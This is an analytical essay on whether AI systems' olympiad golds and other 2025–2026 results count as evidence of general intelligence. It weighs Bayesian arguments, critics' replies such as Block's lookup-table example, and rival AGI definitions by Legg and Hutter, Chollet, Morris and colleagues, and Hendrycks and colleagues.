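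Spatial reasoning is still a weakness. Nobody seems to have published results for the newest models on the loop-counting puzzles, so GPT-5.5's score of 10.6% may be well out of date. But position and number were still the main sources of error in *Humanity's First Exam* in November. Models also remain inconsistent and still have some trouble with memory. GPT-6.2 Astra still loses 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 when it has to rely on its own notes.

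The visual errors don't fit well with the theory that AI is strong wherever answers are easy to check. A computer can check a count of coffee mugs as easily as the answer to an AIME problem, so reinforcement learning should work for both. Developers may have put less effort into counting than into mathematics, in which case the weakness could disappear quickly once they work on it. Google DeepMind is now offering $50,000 worth of merchandise to people who find more everyday questions that the models get wrong.

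## Does a feat that shows intelligence in a person show it in a machine?

When a student wins gold at the IMO, we assume the student can also count coffee mugs. We can't make the same assumption about an AI system, since a model that solves FrontierMath problems may be unable to count the loops in a tangle. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines as we judge one another, by what they do. But when we judge a person by a feat, we also rely on what we already know about people, and much of that doesn't apply to machines.

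We can assume some things about a student who wins a medal just because the student is human. Nearly all humans can count mugs, follow a conversation and learn the rules of a new game. We infer the rest from the medal. Spearman observed that human abilities are correlated, so a medallist is probably better than average at physics too.

### What a medal predicts about a person

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) provides the best evidence on what IMO scores predict. It traced the mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% had the honour of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.2% won a Fields Medal.

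Contestants with higher scores did better on every measure. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. The average contestant scored 16, so a student with 36 was about 20 percentage points more likely than average to earn a doctorate. Points on the hardest problems predicted these outcomes more strongly than points on the easy ones. If the same were true of machines, their full marks in 2026 would be stronger evidence of intelligence than their 35 points in 2025, which came from the five easier problems.

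The gap was widest at the top. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments, though only about nine people in the whole sample won one, so that figure depends on a few careers. Winning an Olympiad medal might have helped their careers, but an earlier draft, Gaulé (2018), gives evidence that the link reflects talent instead.

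The study covers only careers in mathematics, so it can't show that medallists are good at anything else. Even within mathematics there are many exceptions. Ernest Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, point out that many top mathematicians didn't do well in such contests and many top scorers became competent but unremarkable mathematicians.

The same Olympiad score also predicts different research output for different contestants. Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Worse universities and better-paid work outside mathematics could explain this. Agarwal and Gaulé also consider whether students from poorer countries trained harder for the contest, so that the same score reflected less ability. They have some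 doubts about this, because rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials. But it is sound to infer less ability from the same score when it took more training, and the inference is stronger for an AI system that has practised on millions of problems.

### The same medal as evidence about a machine

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on background knowledge. In terms of odds, it is

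odds after gold = odds before × (chance of gold if general) / (chance of gold if not general)

Suppose we start by giving an AI system a 10% chance of having general intelligence, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a system with general intelligence would win gold half the time and one without it would win 1% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 50, so a gold medal raises the odds to 50 to 9 and the probability to about 85%. If a system without general intelligence would win 25% of the time, the ratio is 2, and a gold medal raises the odds to 2 to 9 and the probability to only 18%.

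| Chance of gold without general intelligence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of general intelligence after gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 10 | 53% |
| 25% | 2 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |

The medal is the same in every row. All that changes is how easily a narrow system could have won it.

The 50% rate assumed for generally intelligent machines may be too high. Most people have general intelligence and would score close to zero at the IMO, and a machine with roughly their abilities would do no better. If generally intelligent machines won gold only 5% of the time and narrow ones won 25% of the time, a medal would lower the probability that a machine has general intelligence from 10% to about 2%. Similarly, if a stranger answering by text instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers, we would suspect a calculator.

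These rates are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real ones. But there is good reason to think the narrow rate is well above 1%, since specialised provers went from one point short of gold in 2024 to full marks in Deedy Das's informal test in 2026. The relevant group is systems whose makers set out to win gold, which excludes most narrow programs, such as chess engines, that would score nothing. Even for that group, we can't calculate a rate from the successes, because companies seldom announce their failures.

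Knowing that the system is an LLM is of limited help, because developers can train an LLM for a particular task, as DeepSeek did when it trained its prover to write and mark proofs. Davis and Marcus complained that neither company behind the two 2025 systems had explained why its system did so much better than earlier LLMs. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the new techniques would work on any other kind of problem. That was a fair description of the evidence in July 2025, when outsiders could not try the systems on anything else.

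### What a second field adds

Success in other fields can make the evidence strong again. Suppose the system that won gold, whose probability of having general intelligence is still only 18%, is also tested on something far from mathematics, such as planning a small company's move to a new office. Suppose too that gold-winning systems with general intelligence would pass half the time, and those without it 2% of the time, because training in proofs helps little with planning a move. A pass then has a ratio of 25, and the two results together have a ratio of 50. This brings the probability back to 85%, although neither result was decisive alone.

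The choice of second test matters a great deal. Suppose it is a programming contest that 75% of gold winners with general intelligence would pass, along with 60% of the other gold winners. A pass is then only 1.25 times as likely with general intelligence as without it, and raises the probability of general intelligence from 18% to 22%. Success in one real field is somewhat linked to success in others in this way. In the training experiments on Qwen, practice in mathematics also raised scores in programming and science, so a gold medal makes success in those fields less surprising even in a system that can do little else.

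Dependence has the same effect over a longer list. Four tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 10% to 64% if the results were independent. If every system that passes one test passes all four, whether or not it has general intelligence, the first pass raises the probability to 18% and the other three add nothing. The figure for any real set of tests lies between these extremes. Because AI benchmarks are strongly correlated, it is probably well below the figure reached by counting each success as independent evidence.

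Part of this dependence comes from the developers. A company that can afford to train a model on olympiad problems can also afford to train it on law exams and physics papers, so one large budget may produce success in all three. A critic could say that such a model has many separate skills rather than general intelligence.

This objection weakens as AI solves hard problems in more fields. General intelligence means having skills that are both broad and deep, so a model with enough deep skills has it, however it acquired them. It is still unclear how the model would do on tasks that nobody trained or tested it for, so results on unfamiliar tasks such as the ARC-AGI-3 games are more useful evidence than another exam result.

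The same arithmetic applies to failures, which the commentary's three tiers have no rule for. Suppose a system with an 85% probability of having general intelligence repeatedly fails some easy task. If 10% of systems with general intelligence would fail like this and 40% of those without it would, the ratio is 1/4, and the probability falls to about 59%. People will disagree about the 10% and the 40%, but these estimates make the disagreement specific.

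### Like outputs, unlike causes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied to the commentary in *Nature* and at greater length online. Much of their reply is about benchmarks that developers can game, but their deeper argument comes from psychology, where researchers learnt long ago that very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

In a 1964 experiment, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that they could reason flexibly about people. This is a better objection to the Olympiad evidence than the charge of memorisation, because it applies even though the contest problems were new. Success on new examples of a familiar kind of task doesn't show ability at other kinds.

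In a second example, people and LLMs both rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when told that the matter was uncertain. The cases where they agreed did not reveal this difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed information they should have needed, then became unreliable after small changes to the questions. Answering correctly without the necessary information is hardly evidence of medical reasoning.

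Given these examples, Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that task performance is "not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". That could mean that no performance on a task proves general intelligence, which Chen and colleagues accept, since they say that no single test is definitive. Or it could mean that performance doesn't make general intelligence more likely, but that conflicts with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' own statement that "General intelligence would presumably entail strong benchmark performance." If it would, and if systems without general intelligence sometimes do badly, then by Bayes' rule a strong performance must raise the probability of general intelligence at least a little. The two sides really disagree about how much it raises that probability.

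The examples also support looking past behaviour less than they seem to. We think pigeons lack flexible reasoning because of other things they fail to do. In the news study, the difference between people and models also appeared in their answers, once researchers looked at the uncertain cases. In both examples, looking at a wider range of behaviour corrected the misleading impression. Salvaggio's *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that an LLM that passes the bar exam merely behaves as if it knows the law. It then adds that current systems don't even behave that way in legal practice, where valuing truth matters. The second claim is much stronger, and it too is about behaviour.

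An LLM's way of solving a problem can also differ from a person's without being worse. In 2025 several models solved the Olympiad's triangle problem by algebra where a person would look at the picture, and their proofs were valid. Critics therefore need to show that LLMs' processes are worse than ours, not just different. They come closest when they point to models' confident verdicts on uncertain evidence, which fit the overconfidence that models showed on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

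Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that general intelligence should have had larger economic effects by now. They cite an estimate that AI automation will raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible product of general intelligence, not a part of it. Their argument is stronger, because the estimate is a forecast and how quickly firms make money from a new worker depends on more than the worker's intelligence.

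### Does the mechanism explain the behaviour away?

In *AI and the human mind*, a shorter reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disputes the comparison between people and machines. Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes, which observers can judge only by their outputs. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. We don't fully understand how it produces thought, and our idea of intelligence comes from it, so we neither have nor need another explanation of what people do. But engineers built LLMs and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", which Vannacci thinks explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence.

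The argument relies on the sound rule that evidence for one cause weakens once we learn that another cause was present. Wet grass suggests rain, but much less so once we learn that a sprinkler was on. If token prediction is enough to produce a correct proof, the proof gives us no further reason to think the system is intelligent.

But the token-prediction explanation is much less complete than the sprinkler explanation. It describes how developers trained the network, not what the network learnt. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both produce text token by token, so that can't explain why GPT-5 scored far higher on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The explanation also leaves out the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, said of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful" and that a detailed account of how their abilities emerged is still missing.

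Evolution is a useful comparison. We know in outline that natural selection shaped the brain by favouring animals that left more offspring. Knowing this doesn't tell us how anyone proves a theorem, and it gives us no reason to doubt that mathematicians are intelligent.

Vannacci's standard for AGI is evidence that the known mechanism alone can't fully account for the system's behaviour. If researchers one day traced every step from an Olympiad problem to an LLM's proof, the LLM would fail that standard, as would any machine its makers completely understood. People might fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. Vannacci could answer that people are the original examples of intelligence, so a full account of the brain would tell us what intelligence is, not show that we lack it. But then a complete explanation of a machine wouldn't by itself rule out intelligence either,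 and we would have to look at what the explanation contained. A process of testing ideas, noticing contradictions and trying something else would support the claim that the machine is intelligent, while retrieval of stored answers would undermine it.

Vannacci is right that researchers can inspect an LLM's training data and internal workings far more freely than they can inspect a brain. Chen and colleagues' rule of not looking inside people's heads is a poor reason to ignore that evidence about machines.

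### Maudlin's fruit and Block's table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related argument at Daily Nous that doesn't depend on knowing how LLMs work. We infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence is the best explanation for it, and the best explanation has to take account of everything we know. When another person answers a question, we know that a human brain produced the answer, without help from a phone. Maudlin compares this with judging fruit in a grocery. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but if many people had been making convincing imitations, a sensible shopper would want more evidence, even though the apple looked the same as before.

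In the earlier calculation, the imitators have raised the chance that something other than a real apple looks like one. Companies that train models to write like people and pass exams may have done the same for intelligence, so Maudlin is right that a double standard isn't automatically a bias. But a shopper who has reason to doubt an apple can cut it open, taste it and plant the seeds, and enough of these tests should settle whether it is real. Another commenter, krell_154, asked whether any performance alone could convince Maudlin. Maudlin answered that none could, because a giant look-up table might produce the same outputs without intelligence.

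That table comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines a team that writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. A machine stores these conversations in a table. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It does the same after each new sentence, so it can reply sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour. Yet it only searches the table, and Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the conversations.

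Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The table is disqualified because its processing is so simple, not because it is unlike a brain's. Block also imagines Martians who behave as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says that denying them intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". According to Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Block now thinks we can attribute minds only to beings with the brain's kind of electrochemical signalling, though the remark Pelczar quotes concerns sentience.

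Some philosophers dispute even this. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that a computer could generate the lookup table from a working model of a human mind. The table would then be a reorganised version of that model, so anyone who thought the model intelligent should think the same of the table. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. Pelczar makes the stronger claim that two systems with the same inputs and outputs, measured where the brain meets the body, have the same cognitive properties whatever happens in between. But Pelczar doesn't think we can yet judge existing LLMs to be cognitive agents.

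Block's example seems to succeed against its target, the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible answers. One possible exception is enough to refute a definition, and the table only has to be logically possible. Block thought that some version of it might also be physically possible, for instance if matter can be divided without limit, but its size is a serious obstacle. Block roughly estimated that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Stuart Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates how long a conversation such a table could handle under the laws of physics, given how much information space can hold and how fast signals can travel. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests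 of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds at most.

The table's size matters to Maudlin's main argument, which was about the best explanation of the evidence, because an explanation that physics rules out can't be the best one. Maudlin calls the size "beside the point", which is true of the definition. Stored answers can't explain Olympiad gold either. By Block's figures, three sentences of 20 words can combine in 10⁴⁵ ways. If only one combination in a billion billion were a proper mathematics problem, a table would still need 10²⁷ entries, each with a proof that someone had already found. AlphaProof practised on 80 million (8 × 10⁷) statements. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 had no known proofs to store.

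Maudlin adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. The table doesn't show that they are, because an LLM doesn't work like one. Block allows that machines could be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, Block writes, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it.

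The more realistic worry is a system somewhere between a lookup table and a mind. Block suggests that a machine could pass as an ordinary person with a modest store of conversations and a bag of tricks. A contest system might likewise combine thousands of remembered techniques with a fast search. A narrow system could win gold this way, which is the reason for taking the 25% row of the table seriously. The same description could also fit a good Olympiad student, who has learnt standard techniques from past papers and tries them in turn. Any difference between the two would have to show in how well each copes when none of the standard techniques work.

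Another of Block's examples suggests a test. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. A spectator could expose him without looking inside his head, by making him play one grandmaster alone. The equivalent test for an AI system is a problem nobody has solved, with no expert to guide the search. Most of OpenAI's October results come close to meeting both conditions, since the company says that one agent produced almost all of them from one prompt.

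## How do rival definitions of general intelligence judge the same record?

People who agree about what AI systems have done can still disagree about whether it amounts to general intelligence, because they mean different things by the term. Chen and colleagues started from "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Other researchers have written more exact definitions, and an Olympiad medal counts for little under any of them.

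### Success in every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, and its rewards can never total more than 1. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

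Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

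In one of Legg and Hutter's simple environments, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. Suppose the shortest program for this game is 50 bits long and the shortest program for an Olympiad exam is 1,000 bits long. The game then has 2⁹⁵⁰ (about 10²⁸⁶) times the weight of the exam. A system that failed to notice the game's pattern would lose far more from its score than a gold medal could add. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

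LLMs fare better than Deep Blue because they can at least attempt almost any task that can be put into words. Their successes in mathematics, programming and physics add little to the sum directly. They matter more as evidence of how the same system would do in the many simpler environments that nobody has tried. The ARC-AGI-3 games, on which the best models now do well, are closer to what the formula measures because, like its environments, they come without instructions. But games designed for people are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all possible environments.

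Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward". Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, but they suspect that people might not do very well compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The definition can therefore rank some agents, but it has no threshold for human-level intelligence.

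The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, there is no obvious reason to give a trivial game so much more weight than an exam.

### Skill that practice can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond its training. Roughly, each task contributes

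value of the task × skill reached × G / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. G, P and E are all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P is the part of that program that the system already has at the start, and E is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. G is the part that someone would still have to write if they had the starting system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.

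Chollet's measure divides how much a task demands generalization (G) by the sum of prior knowledge (P) and experience (E). Suppose a student and a machine reach the same skill at Olympiad mathematics. In this invented example, the student has P = 0.2, E = 0.3 and G = 0.5, a ratio of 1. The machine also has P = 0.2, but it has practised on so many similar problems that E is 0.7 and G only 0.1, a ratio of 0.11. The student therefore scores nine times as high for the same medal. The example shows how practice can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, without adding much intelligence.

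Chollet's example is an OpenAI program that played the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of practice, it beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks. By this standard the 2025 medals show little, because the developers knew what kind of problem to expect and had trained their systems on many like it.

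The formula penalizes LLMs less than it may seem to, because it counts only information relevant to the task. A model trained on most of the internet gets almost no penalty for the parts that don't help. Unsolved problems should also count for more than exam questions, since no training data could contain their solutions.

Yet the formula works poorly for mathematics because it measures information and ignores computing time. A very short program could find a formal proof of any provable statement by trying every possible string of symbols until one passes the checker. A system that starts with the rules of proof therefore already has nearly the whole solution, which puts P close to 1 and G close to 0. Even a great mathematician would then score almost nothing for proving theorems. Chollet mentions computational efficiency as a possible addition to the measure, and that addition seems necessary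 for mathematics.

Chen and colleagues reject learning efficiency as a requirement. In their example, two chess masters reach the same level, but one takes ten times as long. If we knew nothing else about the two, most of us would still expect the faster one to pick up a new game sooner, the ability that interests Chollet. This doesn't show that the slower one lacks general intelligence. Efficiency seems a better guide to how intelligent something is than to whether it is intelligent at all. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, reaches a similar position. One speaker doubts that our everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

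In practice, the ARC tests serve as a proxy for Chollet's formula, and their results are the most important evidence under his definition. Those results counted strongly against general intelligence in LLMs until 2026, but Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 now counts in favor of it.

### Levels of performance, narrow or general

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, replace the yes-or-no question with a grid. One side of the grid is performance, which has five levels above "No AI":

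- Emerging, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent, at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill
- Expert, at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso, at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman, better than everyone

Morris and colleagues also classify systems by generality, as either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They call Deep Blue "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

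The Olympiad results fit the performance scale if we treat the contestants as the skilled group. The AI systems' 35 points in 2025 beat 558 of the 630 students (89%), just short of Expert. Full marks in 2026 beat 659 of 666 (98.9%), just short of Virtuoso. Both ratings are harsh, because IMO students are a far more select group than the adults Morris and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI's win at AtCoder and the proofs of famous conjectures count as superhuman.

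All of this is performance in particular fields. A "Competent AGI" must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading LLMs were only at the Emerging level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports the same classification for systems of about 2024. Today's models are much better, but nobody can say exactly where they belong, because Morris and colleagues didn't choose a set of tasks or specify how many a system must pass, beyond predicting "a very high percentage".

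Morris and colleagues supply a rule about failure, which the commentary lacks. Finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't do adequately is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at some level. Counting the loops in a tangle looked like such a task in July 2026. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement to perform well on "most" tasks, since a system could pass nearly everything and still fail at counting loops. Morris and colleagues also observe that individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks.

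The grid also has no good place for a system that excels in several fields but not in all. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise it for treating generality as either present or absent, and that they propose five levels of generality instead. Their version fits the recent record better, because a model that can win contests in mathematics, programming and theoretical physics is plainly less narrow than Deep Blue, even if it can't yet do most of what people do.

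A follow-up from Google DeepMind, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), drops the single rating. It lists ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, and proposes comparing a system on each one with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Under this scheme, excellent problem-solving can't make up for poor attention.

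Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would do so (1 in 2¹⁰). Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but it must still be well below half. Burnell and colleagues have not yet applied the scheme to real systems, and the example profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They say that good tests are scarce for four of the ten faculties, including learning.

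### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the only definition of the four with scores for LLMs. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

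| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics is one of ten abilities, so even a perfect Olympiad record can add at most 10 points to a model's score. GPT-5 already had all 10, so Olympiad results add nothing to its successors' scores. The mathematics section covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and one of its sample questions is a word problem about counting pens. Because the section tests only to the level of a well-educated adult, a model that could do no more than pass a good school exam would get the same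 mark as one that had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Success in other fields adds little more to the score. Science is worth 2 points within general knowledge, and GPT-4 already had both. Programming is not one of the ten abilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematics also draws on on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 fell 3 points short. It missed two points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) and one for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). Puzzles like those in the ARC tests are better evidence of these abilities than proofs are. A new model that gained all three points but otherwise matched GPT-5 would score only 60, up from GPT-5's 57. The other 40 missing points, including 10 for long-term memory storage and 7 for speed, have little to do with solving hard problems.

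The scores are more than a year old, which is a long time for LLMs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses frontier-model scores from the 2025 table, so it doesn't help place the models of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100 within a year was unlikely. The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the best models still fall short, but don't show by how much.

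### Are equal weights fair?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to prioritize breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 has full marks in two abilities and zero in one, so its total could be anything from 0 to 100, depending on the weights.

Equal weighting still involves a judgment about how to divide up the mind. The list includes three kinds of memory, which together carry 30 points. If we merged them into one ability and averaged GPT-5's scores of 4, 0 and 4, GPT-5 would score about 65% across the resulting eight abilities, and mathematics would count for 12.5% of the total instead of 10%.

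*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but assigns very different weights. Half the score is for sensorimotor ability, and four kinds of reasoning share the other half. Mathematics again counts for 12.5%, but a system with no body could never score above 50%.

The rule for combining scores matters as much as their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and they warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it couldn't store new memories. A simple sum doesn't fit that comparison. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, GPT-5's overall score would be zero, however well it did in mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, identifies both the weights and the combining rule as discretionary.

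Treating 100 as the threshold would also exclude people whose general intelligence nobody doubts. A deaf person could lose all 10 points for auditory processing, and Stephen Hawking would have lost points for reaction time and for moving a pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a score of 100 as mastery across all the tested abilities, which is more than most people have, so a lower score is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. The zero they give for long-term memory storage is much more worrying, because a person who could never retain anything new would be severely disabled. Equal weights are a sensible guard against letting one strong subject hide such a gap, but the separate scores are more informative than the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing them.

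### Who has moved the standard?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the commentary of "redefining what AGI has historically meant". They say the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations and kept broadly that meaning for years, before recent writers weakened it to mean good performance on benchmarks. They cite Legg and Hutter, among others, for the original meaning.

The older texts support the commentary only in part. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, applied it to systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed" and can do nearly any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg independently suggested the term in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book's definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding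 and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. The commentary doesn't require independent goals, so its definition is less demanding than the 2007 book's on that point.

There was never a single original standard for Chen and colleagues to weaken. According to Morris and colleagues, Legg and Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" among computer scientists to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is almost the commentary's definition. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals either, since the rewards come from the environment. It also sets no limits on how the agent works inside, which fits badly with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view that behaviour is not enough.

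Some later definitions were stricter. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Quattrociocchi and colleagues say economic definitions also redefine the term, but Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's threshold at the Virtuoso level, two levels above the older definitions.

Defenders of AI complain, conversely, that critics raise the standard after every success. Chen and colleagues argue, as quoted at Daily Nous, that LLMs already "exceed what we demand of humans". The complaint is much older than LLMs. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck's remark that whenever a computer learnt to do something new, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". Hendrycks and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, one of the commentary's critics, also write that the criteria for AGI "continually shift"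 as AI masters new tasks.

Chollet replies that the critics were often right. In the 1970s, many researchers thought a machine would need general reasoning to play championship chess. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so chess was a bad test. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence to randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. The sensible response would be to find better tests and keep the concept of randomness.

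Critics who rely on Chollet or on Legg and Hutter have not changed their standard in response to AI's results, because both texts discounted narrow skill years before any LLM won a medal. The complaint about changing standards is fairer when a critic named the test in advance. In 2022 Marcus proposed five tasks for judging AGI, one of which was to turn mathematical proofs in ordinary language into symbolic form. AI systems did this in 2026 with major proofs such as OpenAI's on local smoothing. The other four tasks include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so Marcus can consistently say that AI hasn't met his standard, but the success with proofs should count toward it.

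Each new version of the ARC tests is meant to measure the same ability better, which is legitimate. But the next version will require the test-taker to come up with new ideas, which is arguably a different ability from learning a game quickly. If every test stops counting as soon as a machine passes it, no machine can ever meet the definition of general intelligence behind the tests.

### A tangle of abilities

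The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the commentary asks a bad question. In *Turing cycles*, Magnus (2026) calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and says it is best thought of as several related things. The answer to whether AI has it may then be yes in one sense, no in another, and complicated in a third. Magnus adds that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing, and that the term AGI brings to mind science-fiction robots.

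Gubrud was using the term "AGI" by 1997 and Legg by 2001, long before the current boom. Magnus is therefore less convincing when he says people needed the term only because marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning.

Magnus's main point fits the evidence well. GPT-5 met all of Hendrycks and colleagues' criteria for mathematics and none of those for long-term memory storage, so any single answer depends on how much each ability matters. Magnus also accepts that the abilities are related, as the correlations between benchmark scores show. Even if he is right, the question could have a clear answer later. The senses of "human-level" lead to different answers only because AI systems are so uneven, and a machine that matched people in every ability would satisfy all of them.

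The table sets out how each definition judges the record up to late 2026.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on the record | Does the verdict depend on missing data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | High expected reward across all computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | A medal adds almost nothing; success across fields is indirect evidence of a higher score | Yes. Nobody can compute the score, and the human score is unknown |
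| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills, given prior knowledge and experience | Medals won after heavy practice count for little; ARC-AGI-3 counts for much more and now favours the best models | Yes. It needs values of P, E and G for real systems, and there is no threshold |
| Morris and colleagues | A given level of performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Superhuman in parts of mathematics and programming; overall level unsettled | Yes. There is no agreed set of tasks or pass mark |
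| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks in ten equally weighted abilities | GPT-5 is not an AGI, at 57%; later feats in mathematics add nothing to its full marks there | Not for GPT-5. For the models of 2026, yes |
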